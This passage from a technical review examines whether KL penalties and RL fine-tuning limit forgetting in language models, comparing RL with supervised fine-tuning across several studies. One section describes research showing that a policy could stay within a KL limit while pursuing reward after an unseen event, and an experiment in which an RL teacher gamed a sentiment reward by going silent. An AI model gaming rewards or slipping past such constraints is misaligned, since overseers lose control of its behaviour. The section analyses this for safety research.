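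A KL measurement does limit forgetting if it uses prompts from the ability in question. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove such a bound for a model that learns one task after another. Call the policy before the new task "old" and the policy after it "new". Let B be the range of possible scores on the old task, H the maximum length of a response in tokens, and D the forward KL per token, averaged over the old task's prompts and the old policy's responses. Then

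| old score − new score | ≤ B · √(H · D / 2).

The proof has four steps:

1. On a single prompt, the expected score can change by at most B times the total variation distance between the two response distributions. That distance is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses.
2. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most √(KL/2).
3. Averaging over prompts gives an average of square roots, which by Jensen's inequality is at most the square root of the average.
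4. The KL of a whole response is the sum of the KLs of its tokens, or H · D.

The bound holds for any score with a limited range, including accuracy and refusal rate. It doesn't hold for coverage, because the expected number of tries until a correct response has no upper limit.

This quantity differs from the usual KL penalty in the direction of the KL and the choice of prompts. The direction matters less because total variation is symmetric, so the same proof works with reverse KL on the old task's prompts. The choice of prompts is essential. Luo and colleagues conclude that KL on the current task can stand in for KL on the old one only when the two sets of prompts are close enough. In their experiments on vision-language models, the usual penalty did not reliably reduce forgetting.

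Even when the KL is measured on the right prompts, the bound is very loose. For 1,000-token responses and a KL of 0.001 nats per token, it allows a loss of √0.5, or 71% of the score range. At 2,000 tokens, it allows a loss of the entire range, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 5 percentage points at 1,000 tokens would require a KL of at most 0.000005 nats per token.

Better inequalities would not help much, because at 1 nat per response a success rate of 90 per cent can fall to 24 per cent, a loss of 0.66. The bound is pessimistic because it covers the case where every change in the policy lowers the score. Much of the KL between two real policies may come from wording, length or layout, which have little effect on accuracy. A small KL on the old task's prompts is therefore good evidence that the model still performs the old task, but a moderate KL is weak evidence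 either way.

### The local picture

Over short distances KL grows with the square of the distance, as in the earlier ten-step example. If Δ is the vector of changes in the weights since the base model, then on any set of prompts

KL ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of g gᵀ over the prompts and the base model's responses, and g is the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the weights. Forward and reverse KL have the same quadratic term, so the difference between them matters only for larger changes. The set of prompts enters through F. In the two-weight model, the KL on training prompts is roughly 0.05 · (2u + v)² and the KL on other prompts is roughly 0.05 · (u − 2v)².

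Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a 2017 method for training a network on a series of tasks. After each task, it estimates how sensitive the network's outputs are to each weight, then penalizes changes to the sensitive weights. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *CFA* that a KL penalty towards a reference model is, to leading order, the penalty that EWC approximates. But EWC usually computes the Fisher matrix, which measures this sensitivity, on the old task's data, while the KL penalty in RL effectively computes it on the new task's prompts.

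EWC also approximates the matrix by its diagonal, one number per weight, because the full matrix for a billion weights would have a billion billion entries. In the example, the diagonal penalty for the other prompts is proportional to u² + 4v², which penalizes both runs, although the first does no harm.

Estimating even the diagonal of the Fisher matrix requires data from the old task, which developers may no longer have. Luo and colleagues replace this estimate with a record of which weights moved most while the model was learning that task. They show that a weight's expected squared movement is proportional to its Fisher value times a coefficient that depends on the weight. Ranking weights by movement is therefore reliable only if that coefficient varies little among them. The method protects no weights during the first task, because it has not yet recorded any movement. It is thus designed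 to protect skills from earlier rounds of fine-tuning, and protects those from pretraining only indirectly.

### The transfer coefficient

Kumar and colleagues ask how much a penalty on one set of prompts protects an ability that other prompts test. They use the term anchors for the inputs on which a penalty compares the current model with the reference. In ordinary RL these are the training prompts. Write F_anchor for the curvature matrix of the penalty on the anchors and F_other for that of the drift on the other ability's prompts. The transfer coefficient is

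κ = max over directions d of (dᵀ F_other d) / (dᵀ F_anchor d),

where d ranges over the directions in which training can move the weights. It is the worst-case ratio of drift on the other prompts to drift on the anchors. If the divergence on the anchors is at most ε, then to second order the divergence on the other prompts is at most κ · ε. When the drift on the other prompts is a KL, accuracy there changes by at most √(κε/2), by the same argument that Luo and colleagues use.

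In the two-weight model with training prompts as the only anchors, κ is infinite because moving the weights along (−1, 2) lowers log-odds on the other prompts without changing anything on the training prompts. An infinite κ means the penalty would not limit movement in this direction, but forgetting may not happen, because training may never move the weights that way.

If half the anchors are a third kind of prompt, on which log-odds change by v alone, the coefficient drops from infinity to 13. An average KL of 0.001 nats on the anchors then limits the KL on the other prompts to about 0.013 nats, and the change in accuracy to 8 percentage points. The model's outputs on the added prompts must change when the weights change in ways that would damage the protected ability, but the prompts need not resemble that ability. Kumar and colleagues even use sequences of random tokens as anchors. In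 their experiments on vision-language models, these generally protect the worst-hit ability better than curated real examples.

Such anchors have limits. Kumar and colleagues divide forgetting into collateral drift and interference. Collateral drift comes from weight changes that don't affect the trained task, like the difference between the two runs above. Weight decay, noise in the sampled gradients and the optimiser's rescaling of each weight cause this drift, and a penalty can remove it without harming performance on the new task. Interference comes from changes that the new task needs. For example, a model that learns a new meaning for the plus sign will get worse at ordinary arithmetic. Reducing interference requires either information about the threatened ability or a smaller gain on the new task.

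Nobody can compute κ for every ability of a large model, so Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on a network of 4,810 weights. They built ten abilities into it, trained it with GRPO on a new task, and compared random anchors, curated anchors covering six of the ten abilities, and a mixture. The rank correlation between κ and the loss of accuracy was 0.93. This strongly supports the theory as an explanation of the loss, but it is weaker evidence that κ can predict the loss before training, because they computed κ on the directions the training runs had taken. When they estimated those directions before training, the correlation was about 0.64.

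On the four abilities outside the curated set, κ was between 7.4 and 19.3 for curated anchors and between 2.0 and 3.3 for random ones. The advantage of random anchors depends on the setting. In a harder version, where each ability used few input directions and some overlapped strongly with the new task, curated anchors protected the abilities they covered better than random anchors did.

### How long the approximation lasts

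The transfer coefficient and EWC rely on the quadratic form, which is accurate only near the base model. Kumar and colleagues derived a trust radius for it and tracked a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model through 600 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty. The weights left the radius within about 120 steps, so by this standard the quadratic form covers only the first fifth of a fairly short run.

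The quadratic form underestimated the true penalty by 3 to 7 per cent throughout the run, a much smaller error than leaving the radius suggests. The relative error is at most z + z²/4, where z is the distance moved divided by the radius, so leaving the radius means only that this limit has passed 125 per cent. This was a single run, however, and its penalty compared average token embeddings instead of using KL, which changes more sharply when the reference model gives a token very low probability.

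The error also came from the anchors, and it could be larger on other abilities. In the small network, the bound with random anchors held for every ability during the first 100 steps. Later in training, the ratio of drift on other prompts to drift on the anchors exceeded κ, by up to twelve times with curated anchors. A corrected version of the bound held at every checkpoint, but the correction requires measurements on the other ability's prompts, and anyone who has those prompts can test the ability directly.

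### When the base model is itself an imitation

Developers often want more than closeness to the base model. They want the model to keep behaving like the people whose text it learned to imitate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty towards an imitator doesn't ensure this, especially in unfamiliar situations.

Their first point is that KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a new policy can be close to the base model, and the base model close to the person it imitates, while the new policy is far from the person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, and the base model, being unsure, gives it a probability of 1 per cent. The KL from the person to the base model, which imitation training minimises, is only about 0.01 nats. A new policy identical to the base model has a KL of zero from it, but the KL from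 the new policy to the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, a Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the person it imitates and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the person's behaviour so far, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, then predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. Its program is longer by K bits, the number needed to describe the event, the reward and the search for good actions.

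Past data can't distinguish the two hypotheses, because both have predicted it equally well. The imitator must therefore keep at least 2^(−K) of its belief on hypotheses of the second kind. An RL policy can wait for the event and then pursue reward, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most K · ln 2 nats. If K were 20, this limit would be 13.9 nats, however long the policy continued and however strongly the person would have objected.

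More data on the person hardly helps. It makes some events familiar, but there are still simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The paper also reports an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model, as the base model. The RL policy played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. The policy's total KL over the conversation had a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats instead of a penalty. The policy learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the KL limit, but after them the base model also gave more silence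 a high probability, so staying silent added almost no KL. A language model used as a judge preferred the original Mixtral's teaching in 85 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat policy and 89 per cent with the 20-nat policy.

In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the KL per token was lower, but silence was about as frequent as in shorter conversations at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL rather than the average per token. They also judge, without measuring it, that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. Since e^10 is about 22,000, they infer that the policy was more than 10 nats from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of the model.

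The theorem has limits, several of which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. No one can run the ideal imitator, and a real language model may assign less probability to strange hypotheses. The experiment confirms that a policy can switch a real base model into a simple pattern with little divergence from that model, but not that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general. Finally, the theorem proves only that a harmful policy exists within the allowed divergence, not that training would find it.

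A tight enough limit would still work. If the total were limited to 1 nat, a behaviour that the base model shows once in a million conversations could rise to at most about 10 per cent of conversations. Common recipes are much looser, since a coefficient of 0.01 can allow 100 nats.

Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation instead of KL would be worse, because only reward-maximising actions could gain probability, even if the base model were a perfect copy of the person. They propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. With high probability, this is no higher than the person's probability of taking that action, so a policy within a given KL of the imitator is at least as close to the person. Where the hypotheses disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder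 is the probability that the system asks a human for help. Computing this imitator exactly is infeasible, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test.

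## Experiments comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning

A KL penalty on the training prompts can't guarantee that other abilities survive, but they may survive anyway. Researchers usually test this by training copies of one model on the same new task, some with RL and some with SFT, and then testing them on abilities the task did not involve. Three groups working independently at about the same time each found that RL causes far less forgetting than SFT, even without a KL penalty, but they disagree about the reason.

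### Three text tasks and a robot arm

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or software tool use, one task per run. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and set β to zero. SFT needs full solutions, which the mathematics data lacked, so they sampled up to 16 answers per problem from DeepSeek-R1 and kept one that reached the right result. They did the same for chemistry with GPT-4o. SFT therefore trained the model to imitate another model's way of writing as well as to do the task.

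The group measured forgetting on six benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. A method can seem to preserve old abilities only because the model learned little from it, so they trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and schedules. They then compared each method's best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and accuracy on the old benchmarks.

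RL raised accuracy on the new task with little change in scores on the old benchmarks, whereas every gain from SFT came with a drop in those scores. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their old ability at modest accuracy on the new task but lost it quickly as they approached high accuracy.

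OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, showed the same pattern when the group trained it to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers. The group also repeated the SFT runs on chemistry with larger models, of 7 and 14 billion parameters, which started with better general scores but showed the same trade-off.

### A toy task with several right answers

Shenfeld and colleagues also built a small test called ParityMNIST, because language-model runs take too much compute to repeat hundreds of times. The network takes a picture of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on 500 such pictures, with labels drawn at random from the correct answers, and on 500 pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on parity alone and tracked how well it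 still classified the clothing.

RL rewarded the network for answering with any digit of the right parity. One version of SFT taught it to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. All of these labels were correct, yet SFT damaged clothing recognition more than RL did at the same parity accuracy.

The labels contain an arbitrary preference. If the base network spreads its probability evenly over the five correct digits, always answering 0 gives a reverse KL of ln 5, or 1.6 nats, from the base network. Answering 0 half the time and 4 half the time gives 0.9 nats, and keeping the even spread gives zero. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses this effect in a linear softmax classifier, where fitting the demonstrator's preference among correct answers can shift the boundary between right and wrong ones and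 so disrupt earlier predictions. Exact policy gradients avoid the problem if the correct answers start out equally likely, but plain gradients widen any initial gap between them, as in the four-response example earlier.

The group then changed only the labels used for SFT. They took one set from the base network's predictions, after removing the wrong digits and rescaling the rest. SFT on these "oracle" labels preserved more clothing recognition than RL did and gave the best trade-off in the experiment. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network did as well as RL. Because the training method stayed the same, these results are stronger evidence than a correlation. They show that, at least in the toy task, SFT causes forgetting because of which correct answers the network is trained to reproduce.

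### What predicts the loss

For each ParityMNIST run, the group compared the loss in clothing recognition with the forward KL from the base network, measured on the parity pictures. The runs of RL and both versions of SFT fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit gave an R² of 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Other measures did worse:

| Change from the base network | R² |
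|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weights, weighted by Fisher values | 0.58 |
| Internal activations (Euclidean distance) | 0.55 |
| Weights (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |

The group also tested the popular idea that RL forgets less because it changes only a small fraction of the weights. They traced this sparsity to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that loses very small updates to rounding. With 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically.

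For the language models, the fit to forward KL had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues call the relationship an empirical forgetting law and say they lack a mechanism for it.

The law describes what usually happened in one family of runs, so it is compatible with the two-weight example in the previous section, where two runs had the same KL on the training prompts but very different effects elsewhere. All the ParityMNIST runs started from the same network and learned the same task, with learning rates that differed by a factor of more than 300. A higher rate tends to increase both the KL and the forgetting, which would produce part of the correlation even if neither caused the other.

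### Forward or reverse KL

Forward KL predicts forgetting best, but the theorem in the same paper concerns the successful policy with the smallest reverse KL from the base model. If the base model sometimes errs, every policy that never errs has infinite forward KL from it, so forward KL can't rank perfect policies. The paper's definition of the oracle labels has the same flaw. It uses the perfectly accurate distribution with the smallest forward KL from the base network, which doesn't exist if that network ever gives a wrong answer.

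Fixing the success rate slightly below 100 per cent partly solves the problem. For both directions of KL, the policy closest to the base model then scales the base model's probabilities by one factor for correct responses and another for wrong ones. This is because each KL splits into a term that depends only on the success rate and a term that is zero when the proportions within each group match the base model's. As the success rate approaches 100 per cent, this policy approaches the base model conditioned on success, so the oracle labels are a sensible choice despite their definition.

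The size of forward KL remains a problem for using it to predict forgetting. If a base model is right half the time, the nearest policy that is right 99 per cent of the time has a forward KL of 1.6 nats and a reverse KL of 0.64. At 99.99 per cent, the figures are 3.9 and 0.69. Forward KL more than doubles, though the policy has only dropped nearly all its remaining mistakes and kept its correct answers in the same proportions. Nothing in the theory suggests that the more accurate policy should forget twice as much.

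In the toy experiment, forward KL may have predicted forgetting slightly better than reverse KL because it keeps growing after reverse KL levels off. Suppose a network shown an even digit puts 99 per cent of its probability on the answer 0 and spreads the remaining 1 per cent over the other four correct answers. Cutting that remainder to 0.01 per cent raises forward KL from 3.2 to 6.9 nats, but reverse KL only from 1.5 to 1.6. If forgetting continues during that late stage of training, only forward KL will reflect it. The difference in R² (0.96 for forward KL, 0.93 for reverse) is too small to decide which direction matters.

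### A second comparison, with safety tests

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on one of three tasks: IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit; MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam; or Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number. They measured forgetting on the other two tasks, as well as on a set of mathematics problems and two safety tests. The SFT answers came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with the wrong ones filtered out. GRPO used a fixed anchor with β = 0.05.

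For the two larger models, the changes in percentage points were:

| Model and training task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
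| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss is a small improvement. GRPO matched or beat SFT on most of these tasks, and SFT learned clearly more only on IFEval, so GRPO's advantage doesn't come from learning less. Llama lost more than Qwen on all three tasks, even though the teacher came from the same family as the Llama model.

SFT also made the model worse at ordinary conversation. Before training, an automatic judge preferred the Llama model's chat responses to GPT-4's 41.6 per cent of the time. That rate fell to 11.6 per cent after SFT on MMLU and to zero after SFT on Countdown, but stayed above 41 per cent after RL on either task. The rate may have fallen to zero because the model now treats every request like a Countdown puzzle, which is different from losing what it knew.

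Chen and colleagues also tested the forgetting law on their two smallest models. In every case, GRPO had the lowest forward KL and the smallest performance loss on other tasks. But across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and performance loss was only 0.52, so a linear fit accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation in that loss.

Some individual results contradict the law. Llama 1B reached a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing on other tasks, while Qwen 1.5B reached a KL of only 3.0 after SFT on its own correct MMLU answers and lost 14 points. Response length may explain part of this difference, because KL adds up over tokens. But even within a single task, a higher KL doesn't always mean a greater loss. Llama 1B had a higher KL after learning MMLU from the larger model's answers than from its own (48 against 39), but it lost less (29 points against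 35). KL on the new task may help compare similar runs, but no particular value is safe for every task.

### The penalty, the weighting or the data

The main differences between GRPO and SFT are that GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, weights each response by its advantage, and trains on responses from the current model. Removing these one at a time should show which prevents forgetting.

The KL penalty is mostly unnecessary for limiting forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues did not use one in their language-model and robot experiments. Chen and colleagues compared β = 0.05 with β = 0 and found similar trade-offs between learning the new task and forgetting, except for Llama models trained on IFEval, where the run without the penalty did not match the run with it. IFEval was also the only task on which GRPO with the penalty caused Llama 8B to forget noticeably. The penalty may therefore matter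 only where the rest of the method does not prevent forgetting.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that also accepts images, on seven question-answering tasks one after another. By the end, accuracy on a task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that was not in the sequence, the score fell from 47.5 to 30.6 with SFT and rose to 48.3 with GRPO. SFT on all seven tasks at once also lowered the score, to 33.2, so most of the drop did not come from training in sequence.

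Removing the penalty barely changed the average over the seven trained tasks, 59.5 against 60.0, but training became unstable on the last three, and Lai and colleagues had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints. The result for the trained tasks also doesn't carry over to every ability. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, the score fell from 86.6 to 74.2 without the penalty and rose to 88.5 with it when the prompt asked for reasoning first. When the prompt asked for a direct answer, the score without the penalty rose as well.

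Other RL methods can also reduce a pretrained model's performance. In the same study, the RL algorithm ReMax cut the MMLU-Pro score to 35.4 when the prompt asked for reasoning. Luo and colleagues later reported that RL does cause forgetting.

Lai and colleagues attribute the advantage of RL to the way it weights responses. They measure the risk of an update g by gᵀFg, where F is the Fisher matrix on the earlier tasks. Under some technical assumptions they prove that, on average,

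risk of an RL update = Var(r) × risk of an SFT update + a small error,

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward on that prompt. With rewards between 0 and 1 the variance is at most 1/4. It is 0.09 when the model is right nine times out of ten and zero when it is always right. RL therefore makes small changes on prompts the model has already mastered.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, the risk grows with the square of the update, so a factor of 1/4 only means a step half as long. A lower learning rate would give SFT the same protection, and the theorem doesn't establish how many steps each method needs to learn the task. In the experiments, SFT had ten times the learning rate of RL. Second, GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. This makes the average squared advantage 1 whatever the variance, so the protective factor cancels out.

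Chen and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, which weights responses by the reward alone. The models learned much less under REINFORCE, with about as little forgetting as under GRPO. On Countdown, Llama 8B gained 7.5 points under REINFORCE and 60.4 under GRPO. Forgetting differed most between the two methods after training on IFEval, when Llama lost 7.7 points on other tasks under REINFORCE and 3.4 under GRPO, compared with 27.8 under SFT.

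Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the source of the responses from the use of wrong ones:

| | Correct responses only | Correct and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| From the current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| From other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples from the current model and imitates only the correct responses. SimPO trains on pairs, making the correct response more probable than the wrong one. 1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO, and SimPO like SFT, both in forgetting and in KL from the base model. Learning from wrong responses therefore doesn't explain the difference between GRPO and SFT. On-policy data might, but the two on-policy methods also differ from the other two in who wrote the responses, and a model's own correct answers are close to the base model even if they weren't sampled from its current version.

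### How fresh the answers need to be

Chen and colleagues separated these two possibilities with a method they call Self-SFT. They sampled five responses to each prompt from the instruction-tuned base model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. This closely resembles training on the oracle labels in the toy task, ParityMNIST, because in both cases the model imitates its own correct answers. Training on oracle labels caused less forgetting than RL in the toy task, but Self-SFT caused severe forgetting in the language models, such as the 35-point loss for Llama 1B on MMLU.

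The number of possible answers may explain the difference. ParityMNIST has only ten outputs, so labels from a few hundred pictures give a good estimate of the whole distribution. A reasoning task has vastly more possible responses, and five samples cover almost none of them. Suppose the base model generates five correct responses, each of which had a probability of e⁻⁵⁰. A model that learns to produce only those five, equally often, has a reverse KL of about 48 nats from the base model.

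Fresh samples don't have this effect. When responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of their log-probability is

Σ π(y) ∇ ln π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to one. Imitating its own unfiltered responses therefore doesn't move the model on average. If the model imitates only the correct ones, what remains is the gradient of the success rate, and this shrinks towards zero as the rate approaches 100 per cent. With stored responses the cancellation ends after the first update. Training then keeps pulling the model towards the exact wording of the stored text, even on prompts it already answers correctly.

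Regularly replacing the stored responses should therefore help. Chen and colleagues tested this with Iterative-SFT, which generates new responses at the start of each epoch. The Qwen models trained this way matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task, with little or no forgetting. Iterative-SFT also takes less compute than RL, which needs new responses at every step.

Another of their results fits the explanation less well. When they used saved responses from a GRPO run for SFT, the model forgot only slightly more than with GRPO itself, even though the responses were stale by then. The responses came from many successive versions of the model, so they may have been varied enough to prevent memorisation.

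### Mixture models of old and new behaviour

RL's advantage is surprising if one considers only the direction of KL. SFT minimises the forward KL from the teacher's distribution to the model, while RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL to its optimal policy, which tends to make the model drop uncommon responses.

Chen and colleagues studied this in a simulation where a response is a single number. The target has two bell-shaped peaks, an old one at −3 for existing knowledge and a new one at 3.5 for the new task. They measured learning and forgetting by how much the policy overlaps with each peak.

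When the policy was a single bell curve, forward KL preserved more of the old peak than reverse KL, as is usually expected. By the time overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL. Reverse KL preserved more when the policy had two bell curves, one near the old peak and a spare one at 0.5. It moved the spare curve to the new peak and left the other almost unchanged, while forward KL reduced overlap with the old peak by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model, which has many separate behaviours, is more like the second case.

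The simulation has exceptions too. With a lower learning rate, forward KL preserved the old peak but did not reach the new one. Reverse KL also caused forgetting when the spare curve started further from its target.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. Let w be the share of probability that the model gives to the old behaviour. If the old and new behaviours don't overlap, the forward KL for SFT on new data is

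ln( 1/(1 − w) ) + a term that does not depend on w.

The supervised fine-tuning loss is smallest when w, the old behaviour's share in the model, is 0, so training removes the old behaviour completely, even if the model had learned it perfectly. For RL, the analysis uses the reverse KL to a target in which the old behaviour has a share a, and shows that the minimum is at w = a. If the old and new behaviours are bell curves of equal spread, the pull on an already correct old curve also shrinks exponentially as the peaks move apart.

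However, the SFT target here contains only new behaviour, while the RL target contains both old and new behaviour. According to the paper's formulas for behaviours that don't overlap, forward KL to the mixed target also has its minimum at w = a. Reverse KL to a target with only new behaviour would drive w to zero. In this model, then, the old behaviour survives because the target includes it, regardless of the direction of KL. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan apply the same idea to SFT and prove that if a fraction λ of the training data comes from the old task, the best w is λ.

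The theorems therefore don't explain the experiments without a penalty, where the objective rewarded only the new task. The theorems also assume a model without prompts, so old and new behaviour compete as answers to the same question. In a real model, forgetting on other prompts happens through shared weights.

### On-policy data with a teacher's targets

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on on-policy data, meaning the model's own responses, is enough to prevent forgetting. They used self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which a model answers a prompt and a copy of the model acts as its teacher. The teacher also sees extra information, such as a correct solution or feedback on the answer. At each token of its response, the model learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

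SDPO learned quickly. After training on mathematics, the version with an unchanging teacher scored 56 per cent on a competition exam, compared with 45 for GRPO and 33 for the base model. But its score on logic puzzles fell from 82 to 75 per cent, while GRPO's fell to 81. Across four training subjects, the score on graduate-level science questions dropped by between 1.3 and 4.2 points under SDPO and by at most 0.7 under GRPO.

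The damage from SDPO accumulated when models were trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. The SDPO model's mathematics score fell back to 34 per cent, and its tool-use score ended at 10 per cent, below the base model's 49. A version of SDPO whose teacher moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student at each update collapsed after the third task. GRPO finished above the base model in every category.

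Wang and colleagues explain this by comparing SDPO's target policy with the nearest policy that has the same success rate, which multiplies the probabilities of correct responses by one factor and those of wrong responses by another. They prove that SDPO's target has a higher reverse KL unless the two policies are identical. A teacher shown one particular solution may favor its layout or line of reasoning even when many others are equally good, and the student copies that preference at every token.

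The theorem's inequality holds for any policy, including one that GRPO produces. The theorem therefore shows that self-distillation is not guaranteed to stay close, but not that it drifts further than GRPO. The evidence that it drifts further comes from their measurements, in which GRPO changed the structure of the weights least. Self-distillation can still work under other conditions. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that in their mixture model a related method, SDFT, retains the old behaviour if the demonstrations steer the teacher strongly enough.

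### The learning rate as a rival explanation

Comparisons of RL with SFT change the objective, the data and often the learning rate at the same time. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied them separately in distillation, where a small student model learns to match the token probabilities of a larger teacher. Either the student or the teacher generated the responses, the loss was forward or reverse KL between teacher and student, and the learning rate was 0.00001 or 0.00005. The main students were 1-billion-parameter Llama models trained on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning.

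The learning rate had by far the largest effect on forgetting. At the lower rate, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, whether the teacher or the student wrote the responses. At the higher rate, they fell by 11 to 14 points. In a finer sweep on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's responses forgot slightly less than those trained on their own in almost every matched pair. With forward KL, accuracy on the new task was also almost as high at the lower rate as at the higher one. The pattern was the same when sampled tokens replaced the full token probabilities, which brings the method closer to ordinary SFT.

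On-policy data did help preserve a behavior that these benchmarks don't measure, which is answering in English. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher model to reason in Spanish and counted how often the student then answered in Spanish. Students that trained on their own responses with reverse KL mostly kept answering in English, while students trained with any other combination of data and objective switched almost entirely to Spanish.

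These results are hard to reconcile with the view that on-policy data prevents forgetting in general. They also differ from those of Chen and colleagues, who found that when a model was trained with SFT on its own answers, it forgot less at a lower learning rate but did not reach the accuracy it had at the higher rate, even after more epochs. Shenfeld and colleagues included the rate of 0.00001 in their SFT runs and still found RL clearly ahead.

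The source of the imitated text may account for part of the disagreement. The students in the distillation study learned from a teacher in their own model family, with responses that averaged about 100 tokens. In the mathematics runs, Qwen 3B imitated solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a model from another developer that writes long chains of reasoning. A teacher more similar to the student leaves less for on-policy data to improve. This explanation would support the view that distance from the base model matters more than whether the data is freshly sampled from the model being trained, but no one has yet varied the teacher's distance while holding the learning rate and response length fixed.

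Other conditions matter too. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on a series of tasks and found little forgetting with RL, but only when it was combined with other features of the set-up. Switching to SFT or removing any one of those features brought catastrophic forgetting back. Task novelty is another condition. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* taught Qwen2.5-VL models to solve jigsaw puzzles, a task absent from existing pretraining data. RL still preserved prior knowledge better than SFT, but it learned more slowly.

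## Losing rare correct answers on the trained task

The comparisons of RL with SFT mostly measured damage outside the trained task, but RL can also do damage within it. A model trained on mathematics may score higher overall yet stop solving some problems it used to solve once in twenty tries. The loss hardly affects average accuracy, because these problems contributed little to it.

### Coverage and pass@k

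Let m be the probability that one response to a given problem is correct. The probability that at least one of k independent responses is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − m)^k,

which researchers average over the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and coverage, for which lower is better, is the average of 1/m.

Suppose a model solves problems in the easy half of a test 50 per cent of the time and problems in the hard half 5 per cent of the time. RL then raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to 0.1 per cent.

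| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 27.5% | 45.1% |
| Pass@64 | 98.1% | 53.1% |
| Coverage (tries) | 11 | 501 |

On a single problem, pass@1 and pass@64 rise and fall together because both increase with m. If their averages across problems move in opposite directions, the model must have become worse at some problems. Pass@64 mainly reflects losses on problems that the model rarely solves. When m falls from 90 to 10 per cent, pass@64 stays above 99 per cent. Coverage has no upper limit, so one problem that the model has almost stopped solving can dominate average coverage.

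### How the best answer can fade while reward rises

Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can lose the best response to a prompt even under ideal conditions, an effect they call coverage collapse. Their example has one prompt, a separate logit for each response, and exact gradients, so neither shared weights nor unlucky sampling can cause the loss. At the start, the model needs at most six tries on average to produce the best response. Expected reward then rises throughout training while the probability of the best response shrinks.

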